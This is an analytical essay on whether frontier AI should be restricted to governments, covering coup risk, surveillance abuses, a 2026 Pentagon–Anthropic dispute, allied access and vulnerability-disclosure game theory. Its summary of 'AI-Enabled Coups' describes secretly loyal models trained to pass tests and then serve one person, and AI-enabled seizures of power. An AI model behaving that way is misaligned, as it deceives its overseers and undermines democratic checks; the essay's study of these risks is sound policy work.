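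Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers sent to the National Assembly held back, and its members voted within hours to end martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court later attributed the vote partly to the reluctance of soldiers and police officers.

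Suppose an illegal order needs *n* people, and each has a chance *q* of refusing or exposing it. Then

chance that nobody does = (1 − q)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing to take part, a plan that needs 1,000 people has a 0.004% chance of meeting no refusals. With 100 people the chance is 37%, and with ten it is 90%. Real people don't decide independently, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do, and a single refusal doesn't always stop a plan. But reducing the number of people involved still removes many chances for the plan to fail.

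Exclusive access also makes abuse harder for outsiders to notice. If only the government has a model, independent researchers can't find out what it can do, and phone makers can't use it to look for flaws the police might be exploiting.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, develop this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

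1. Seizing power, or keeping it illegally, has required the cooperation of many people, and this protects democracies.
2. AI that surpasses human experts at work such as planning, hacking and designing weapons could replace many of those people.
3. A few political leaders, officials or company executives may control the best AI.
4. Existing laws and checks assume that people carry out orders, and they may not change in time.

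A small group, or even one person, could therefore take over an established democracy.

The paper names three risk factors. The first is AI with a singular loyalty, built openly to obey a particular leader. A president who replaced soldiers and officials with such systems would no longer need anyone's consent. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody at the developer trains a model to pass its tests and then serve that person once the army or government relies on it. The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, which a small group could use for planning, persuasion and hacking to gain more power. Exclusive access would become more likely if an AI developer's models sped up its own research, because the developer could then pull far ahead of its rivals.

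Restricting frontier AI to states would give governments exclusive access by law. This might reduce the risk of secret loyalties in models if the government audited them thoroughly, but officials could also order that a model be made secretly loyal to them, and no outside customers would be testing the same model.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid uses that could help a coup, train models to refuse them, audit models for hidden loyalties and share strong capabilities among several parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, make sure their AI follows the law rather than one official's wishes, supervise developers more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They don't recommend publishing every model, and vetted access could satisfy most of these recommendations if a legislature, the courts and outside auditors were among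 the approved users.

The premise that AI can replace people is the weakest for now. Models can write exploits and read intercepted messages, but no government has an army of machines that could hold a capital city. Surveillance is dangerous even without such an army, because police need far fewer officers to stop a protest when they know who is organising it.

### Howard's case against restriction

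Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that restricting models could itself cause a disaster. He was responding to a proposal to license frontier models.

A general-purpose model, like a computer, can do almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. On this argument, a regulator who insists on safety has to keep the full model from the public and offer only a narrow service. People with full access then have far more power than everyone else, and they can use the model to build a better one. The licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Anyone who wants power will try to steal the model or get a job at a company or government department that controls it, and the rest of society will have nothing comparable to protect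 itself with.

Howard was writing about companies and thought they would know more than the governments regulating them. State-only access would give governments the full model, but most of Howard's argument still applies, and governments also have police and prisons.

Howard's remedy is less convincing. He wanted to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let everyone have open models. But a citizen with Kimi K3 on a rented computer still has no wiretaps, tax records or police force. Open models are valuable because they help people find flaws in their own phones and let researchers study what AI can do, but they don't make citizens as powerful as a state. Howard's hope that a well-equipped society could protect itself is also much weaker for capabilities with no quick defence, such as help with biological weapons. Securing laboratories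 and equipment, which he also favoured, would help against some of these dangers.

### What governments have done with surveillance

Democracies have repeatedly used surveillance powers against people who were not spies or criminals. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. Its agents bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

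Individual employees have abused their access too. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases to a senator in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's systems over the previous ten years, several of them to spy on lovers or former partners. The number is small for such a large agency, but some cases came to light only because the employee confessed.

FBI staff improperly searched a database of intercepted foreign communications about 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, according to a surveillance court opinion released in 2023. They looked up people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the Capitol riot and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many of these searches may have been careless rather than political, but their targets came from both sides of American politics.

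Commercial spyware comes closest to a test of state-only access. The Israeli company NSO Group says it sells Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone, only to government agencies fighting crime and terrorism. Private individuals cannot legally buy it. NSO vets its customers, and Israel's defence ministry has to license each export.

In 2021, journalists and Amnesty International investigated a leaked list of phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected, and found about 180 journalists on it. NSO disputed what the list was. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found signs on 37 that NSO's Pegasus spyware had infected them or that someone had tried to infect them with it. The same year, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had hacked the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while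 he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. After that party won power in 2023, Poland's new prosecutor general said that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of those people were probably legitimate targets for surveillance.

| Abuse | Began | Who exposed it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | Burglars who took files from an FBI office, then the press | 1971 |
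| Use of Pegasus in Poland | 2017 | Citizen Lab and journalists | 2021 |
| Improper FBI searches | By 2020 | Government auditors and a secret court | 2023 |

We know about these cases only because somebody found them, so they don't show how often governments abuse such powers. Outside groups like Citizen Lab and Amnesty could recognise Pegasus because they had the skills and tools to examine an infected phone. If a frontier model wrote spyware that only a similar model could detect, and only governments had one, those groups might find nothing.

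### Whether the US government retaliated against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about domestic surveillance. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even carry out cyberattacks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic replied that the law alone was not a sufficient limit, because AI enables surveillance in ways existing law was not written to address.

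The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits or be labelled a supply chain risk. He also said he might use a different law to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to do so. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even activity unrelated to defence.

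In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that an official, Emil Michael, wrote after the president's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once it is deployed. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but she objected to a punishment that went much further.

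The government has a serious case too. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different supply-chain law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The majority also rejected the claim that the government had violated free speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two judges had suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions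 as a supply-chain risk.

Supporters of the Pentagon see a constitutional principle at stake. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide what counts as a weapon or as human control, and that several suppliers with different rules could cause confusion in a crisis. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty caused when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes army uniforms from using Claude in its accounts department.

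The government planned to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the other decision, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case.

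Neither court decided whether the June export controls were also retaliation. Officials pointed to the jailbreak Amazon had found. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official also said Fable should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. According to the article, it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of Anthropic explained the controls. The government soon asked OpenAI to limit a release too, which suggests it was worried about more than one company. But OpenAI got to plan a staged launch, whereas Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice. The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for February than for June.

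Anthropic had little power to prevent the surveillance it objected to, because its limits were only contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring built into the government's version of Claude could not block anything or report to the company. A supplier's promise that its model won't be used on citizens therefore depends mostly on the customer's compliance.

### Whether companies would be safer

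A company with an exclusive model could abuse it too. Voters can't remove its chief executive, it has no duty to publish its internal decisions, and *AI-Enabled Coups* treats executives as possible plotters alongside presidents and generals. Fried cites Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, which rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. At the encyclical's presentation, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because commercial incentives affect what they build.

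A company that abuses a model has no police, courts or prisons, and the government can search its offices if it suspects a crime. A government that abuses the same model controls many of the people who would investigate. If a company still builds the model under state-only access, an engineer there could still plant a secret loyalty in it, and fewer outsiders would have a chance to notice.

Wide access does help private abusers, including stalkers, blackmailers and people who hack a former partner's phone. They may well outnumber abusive officials, and what they do is no less harmful to their victims than the same abuse by a state. Filters and identity checks can stop some of this while leaving the model available to others. They do little when a model's weights are open, which is a real drawback of Howard's proposal. But the police can arrest a stalker, and one stalker can't search the messages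 of a whole country as a government could.

### Oversight when the rules are secret

States have courts, legislatures and inspectors, which can be effective even when they work in secret. Justice Department auditors found many of the FBI's improper searches, and the surveillance court demanded changes. After the FBI changed its systems and rules, its searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90% in a year.

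Overseeing an agency is harder when its rules are secret as well as its targets. From 2006, the surveillance court let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a law that allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. Almost nobody outside government knew that judges had read the word so broadly. In 2009, one of the court's judges found that the NSA had repeatedly broken the limits on using the records, but the collection continued. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court heard arguments from both sides in public and held that the law had never authorised the programme.

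People who suspected surveillance had trouble getting a court to rule on whether it was legal. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to another surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove, without classified evidence, that the government was listening to them.

Legislators also depend on the agency they oversee for information. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that CIA staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to examine the agency's treatment of prisoners. Inspectors general can also be dismissed. Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

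The June 2026 order on AI uses a classified test to determine which models it covers. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who may use such a model early or specify how long their privileged access may last. The government and a developer could agree never to release a model more widely. The article argues that controlling access in this way lets a president reward allies and punish enemies, and that large AI companies may accept this control because it protects them from competitors.

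Lin could review Hegseth's decision because Hegseth and Trump had announced it on social media and Anthropic could afford to sue. Even so, Anthropic saw some of the supporting documents only after it sued, and a final ruling took six months. If a government secretly left a small firm off a list of approved users, the firm might never learn there was a decision it could challenge.

A government could publish who may use a model, for what purposes and on whose authority, while keeping individual investigations secret. Judges, inspectors and legislators would need technical staff with their own access to the model, or they would have to believe whatever the agency told them about it. AI could also make audits more thorough, because inspectors can usually read only a sample of an agency's searches, whereas a model could check every one and pass the suspicious cases to a person. The auditing model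 should come from a different supplier than the agency's, because a hidden loyalty in one might otherwise be in both.

### Accountable and unaccountable states

Restricting frontier AI to governments has very different effects depending on the government. In Poland, voters removed the party that was in power when the authorities used Pegasus spyware, and the next government published the number of targets. People in Xinjiang could not vote out the officials who ran the region's police system, and no Chinese court would stop those officials. In a state like that, the restriction gives the ruler another monopoly and a legal reason to punish anyone who runs a model privately.

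Licensing spyware sales to governments did not reliably exclude those that would use the spyware against dissidents. In October 2018, Citizen Lab reported with high confidence that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. Abdulaziz had been in touch with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered the day after Citizen Lab published its report. NSO, which made the spyware, denied that its technology played any part in the killing.

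An accountable government can also become less accountable after it acquires the power. Poland was a democracy throughout, but its governing party had weakened the independence of the courts before the government's use of Pegasus became public. Officials who write an access rule should therefore ask what a successor they distrust could do with it. An expiry date that only the legislature can extend would help, as would giving the courts and opposition parties' technical staff access from the start. Both are much easier to arrange before a government comes to depend on exclusive access to the model.

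Restricting frontier AI to states would take more from the citizens of unaccountable governments than it would give those governments, which can already seize a model from any company on their territory. Citizens would lose open-weight frontier models, which let a dissident check a phone for spyware without permission from a company or an official. But open weights also give the secret police a free model, and the police can make better use of it because they have the files, the cameras and the computers.

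## Countries without access, and rivalry between those that have it

Most governments have no frontier developer to control. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries, according to an index cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*. A rule reserving frontier AI for states would in practice reserve it for those two governments and the friendly governments they chose to supply. Other governments, such as Kenya's, would need permission to use it, just as their countries' hospitals would.

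### What June taught America's allies

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey wrote their paper in August 2026, two months after the US directive that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. They think access to frontier AI is becoming part of national defence. If a country's attackers have the best models and its defenders don't, the country is in much the same position as a firm that patches its software late.

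The June order showed that a foreign government can end this access within days, without warning or published criteria. Customers who used the models through a big cloud company also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Their continuity plans covered a supplier's failure, but not a legal requirement for the supplier to cut them off.

Some allies had already waited for access. Australia got Mythos Preview two months late, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Attackers were only about three months behind, so Australian defenders missed most of the head start. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

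Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its own system, GLONASS, and China developed BeiDou. Europe created Galileo despite its decades-long alliance with Washington. Together the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

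Building several satellite navigation systems wasn't all waste, since phones now combine them to get a better position. Extra frontier AI developers could also bring some benefits, but each one is another company whose model might leak or be sold without safeguards. A restriction that pushes other countries to build their own models could therefore shorten the lead time it provides.

### What a country without a model can do

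Nearly all countries without access to frontier AI are unable to train a frontier model themselves. A single training run should cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while the clusters that frontier developers use need 130 to 180. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as the previous year's frontier models, but it may still face attackers who have the current ones.

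Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate guarantees like those that exist for energy and arms supplies. Washington would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt them where possible and offer some remedy afterwards. But a later president can break such a promise, and Europe's decision to build Galileo suggests that even close allies won't rely on one. Guarantees also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American agreement to a huge AI campus. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House expects to increase fears of a security gap between members and other countries.

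A country can also protect itself by storing a copy of an open-weight model and owning the computers to run it, since nobody abroad can switch these off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough computers to serve a government and its critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the best open models are very large, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was also weak at writing exploits, so it is probably a poor substitute for Mythos in the hardest defensive work.

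A country cannot count on getting the next version of a Chinese open model. China could stop its companies from publishing weights, and the United States was reported in July to be considering limits on Chinese open models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla and others replied in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Countries can also pool their money. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre already has about 550,000. Europe would also still import the chips. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

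Pooling also requires the partners to agree. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. The EU joined in late June, within weeks of losing access to Mythos.

Poorer countries can hardly afford even the cheaper options, though they suffer serious attacks. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica's government to declare a national emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to fix basic security first, because a pound spent there almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training models. This advice is sound, and it implies that losing frontier access isn't yet the biggest problem for most of them.

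### How governments have responded

Britain reportedly began by lobbying Washington for a list of approved countries. In July a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could take away key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Taskforce to improve public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* called for it to pursue leverage, so that both Washington and the American developers would have an interest in supplying Britain. Young British AI infrastructure companies such as Fractile and OLIX could provide leverage, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The government has also begun to buy from domestic firms through the scheme described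 in its *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

Britain's existing leverage turned out to be modest. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI's tests supplied much of the public evidence on how fast rivals caught up with Mythos, so excluding it for long would have left American officials less informed too.

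*Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control any essential part of the AI supply chain by itself. It recommends joining with other middle powers to manage dependence on American models. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 next year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also lists another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

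France and Germany share Britain's doubts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The EU responded in July with a defensive plan for AI cybersecurity (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). It gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). At the end of November, an EU envoy set the much more ambitious goal of catching up with the US and China within 12 to 18 months (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Europe would have trouble meeting that deadline because the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

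Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called the export controls "teething problems" but said the country should "build some agency". The United States Studies Centre advises against a national frontier model. It would prefer Australia to argue for priority access and invest in critical minerals, data centres and specialised data, where the country has more to offer.

### Why weak defences abroad cause harm at home

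Restricting foreigners' access can also harm Americans, who use software that foreigners maintain. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, is Swedish, and the June directive would have barred him from using either model to check code that runs on American phones and cars. Chinese companies make many of the routers and cameras in American homes. In Mosk's study, the number of published flaws in those companies' products grew far more slowly than the number in Glasswing partners' products.

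An attack on a small foreign software project can reach almost anyone. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer in Finland. The altered version had not yet reached most servers.

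Attackers can also use insecure devices in one country to harm another. In October 2016 attackers used a program called Mirai to take over cameras and home routers, many of them in countries such as Vietnam and Brazil, and flood Dyn with traffic. Dyn was an American company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix for much of the day. The NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine, cost the American companies Merck and FedEx hundreds of millions of dollars each.

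A frontier model would not have prevented all of this. Mirai broke into devices by trying factory passwords, and Jia Tan exploited a tired volunteer's trust. Giving foreign defenders access also gives spies more logins to steal. The case for including them is clearest for people who maintain widely used code, because their fixes also protect the American computers that run it.

### Whether fewer parties make agreement easier

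Restricting frontier AI to states would also change how those states deal with each other. Supporters can argue that it would make an agreement on dangerous AI easier to reach.

1. An agreement works only if everyone able to build dangerous AI complies.
2. Two governments can negotiate a treaty more easily than dozens of companies can.
3. A government that controls its developers can make them comply.
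4. Each government can check on the other.

State control would make a reliable agreement more likely because fewer parties would have to comply. If each party independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two parties and 35% with ten.

But most of that gain comes from governments controlling developers, not from excluding users. A government could license training runs and let inspectors into data centres while the public kept using the finished models.

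Restricting frontier AI to states may make it harder for governments to check on each other. Because Moonshot was offering Kimi K3 to the public, AISI and its American counterpart could publish their test of the model a week after it was announced. If only the Chinese army had China's best models, American officials would have to guess how good they were. They might well guess too high, as their predecessors did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Nobody can search a nuclear power's defence ministry without its consent either, whereas a government can search a company that breaks its licence.

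### Whether a state project invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that state projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, will provoke attacks. The paper is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
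2. Rivals would see the attempt coming, because it would need huge data centres and many staff.
3. They could stop it with spies, with cyberattacks on the training run or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tried to win the AI race outright would provoke sabotage from its rivals, and that knowing this should hold every state back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, but want governments to guard chips and model weights from terrorists.

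Sabotage probably wouldn't work so reliably. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has agreed how much progress would justify an attack. A developer can spread its training over several sites, and bombing one doesn't destroy the researchers' knowledge. Secret models would make a government more likely to misjudge its rival's progress, and that mistake could start a war over a project that was nowhere near success.

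People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually believe that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that other states understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept both beliefs but argue that they make a race self-defeating. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack first, and developers in a hurry might lose control of the AI. Even a victory could leave the winning government too powerful for democracy to survive.

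Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only out of fear that the other will. If so, reliable inspections could end the race. But the argument depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. A president who thought that engineers could control the AI and that the country had a safe lead would rather win than stop, even with inspections. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways nobody could guarantee to control. The argument is stronger the more leaders share that fear.

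*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers the narrower question of whether to merge the Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. A merger would stop them from racing one another, and pooling their chips might lengthen their lead over China. The merger might also alarm China into spending more and trying harder to steal the results. A single project is easier to guard than several, but one successful theft would yield everything.

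Hadshar and Davidson found the effects on racing and security hard to predict. They leaned against merging competing projects because it would concentrate power and remove the checks the projects place on each other. That conclusion depends heavily on how the merged project is run. If it had outside auditors and control were divided between several institutions, it might be less dangerous than a private company far ahead of its competitors.

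Under state-only access, several companies could still compete to supply the government, but to a rival this would look similar to a single project. China could no longer buy or copy the best American models, which is much of the purpose of the restriction, but it would also know less about them and might assume the worst.

### Two states and the same software

States also compete over flaws in software they both use. Suppose states A and B run the same operating system and each finds ten flaws in it, two of which the other also finds. Each state either discloses all its flaws, in which case the maker patches them at once, or keeps them all secret. For each flaw a state keeps secret and can still use, it gains 3 points from spying and the other state loses 4. Each state also loses 1 point for every unpatched flaw, because criminals exploit it too. These numbers are invented. The table gives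 A's score first.

| | B discloses | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 0, 0 | −40, 16 |
| A keeps | 16, −40 | −28, −28 |

A does better by keeping its flaws secret, whatever B does. It scores 16 instead of 0 if B discloses, and −28 instead of −40 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both keep their flaws secret and score −28, although both would have scored 0 by disclosing them.

To see what would change the choice, let *v* be the value of spying through a flaw, *h* the harm to the state spied on, *k* the harm criminals do to each state, and *r* the share of flaws that both states have found. Then

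if the other state discloses, keeping pays when v > k

if the other state keeps, keeping pays when v > k + rh

The extra term appears because disclosing a shared flaw also takes it away from the rival. If the two states shared eight flaws instead of two and B kept its flaws secret, A would score −10 by disclosing and −22 by keeping its own secret. With these values, disclosing becomes the better response to secrecy once more than half the flaws are shared. Two states with equally good models might well reach that point. Each would still prefer secrecy if the other disclosed, but would gain only 4 points from it.

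If criminals get better tools and *k* rises above 3, each state should disclose the flaws it holds, regardless of what the other does. A successful restriction keeps *k* low, which makes it more attractive for governments to keep those flaws secret.

An agreement to disclose could help, because the states will face this choice repeatedly. A state that cheats gains 16 points once, but it loses 28 in every later round if the other state stops disclosing in response. But A can see only which flaws B reports, not which ones it keeps. B might also stop using the software. It could then keep every flaw at no risk to itself, while A would have no reason to keep any. China has been moving toward that position by switching its government offices from American to domestic software.

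Giving the software's maker the same model would reduce the stakes without a treaty. If the maker found and fixed 80% of the flaws before either state could use them, each state would lose 5.6 points from mutual secrecy instead of 28.

A country with no model of its own has even more reason to want the two states to disclose the software flaws they find. If it runs the same operating system and both states spy on it as much as they spy on each other, it loses 98 points when both keep the flaws secret, 80 to the states' spies and 18 to criminals.
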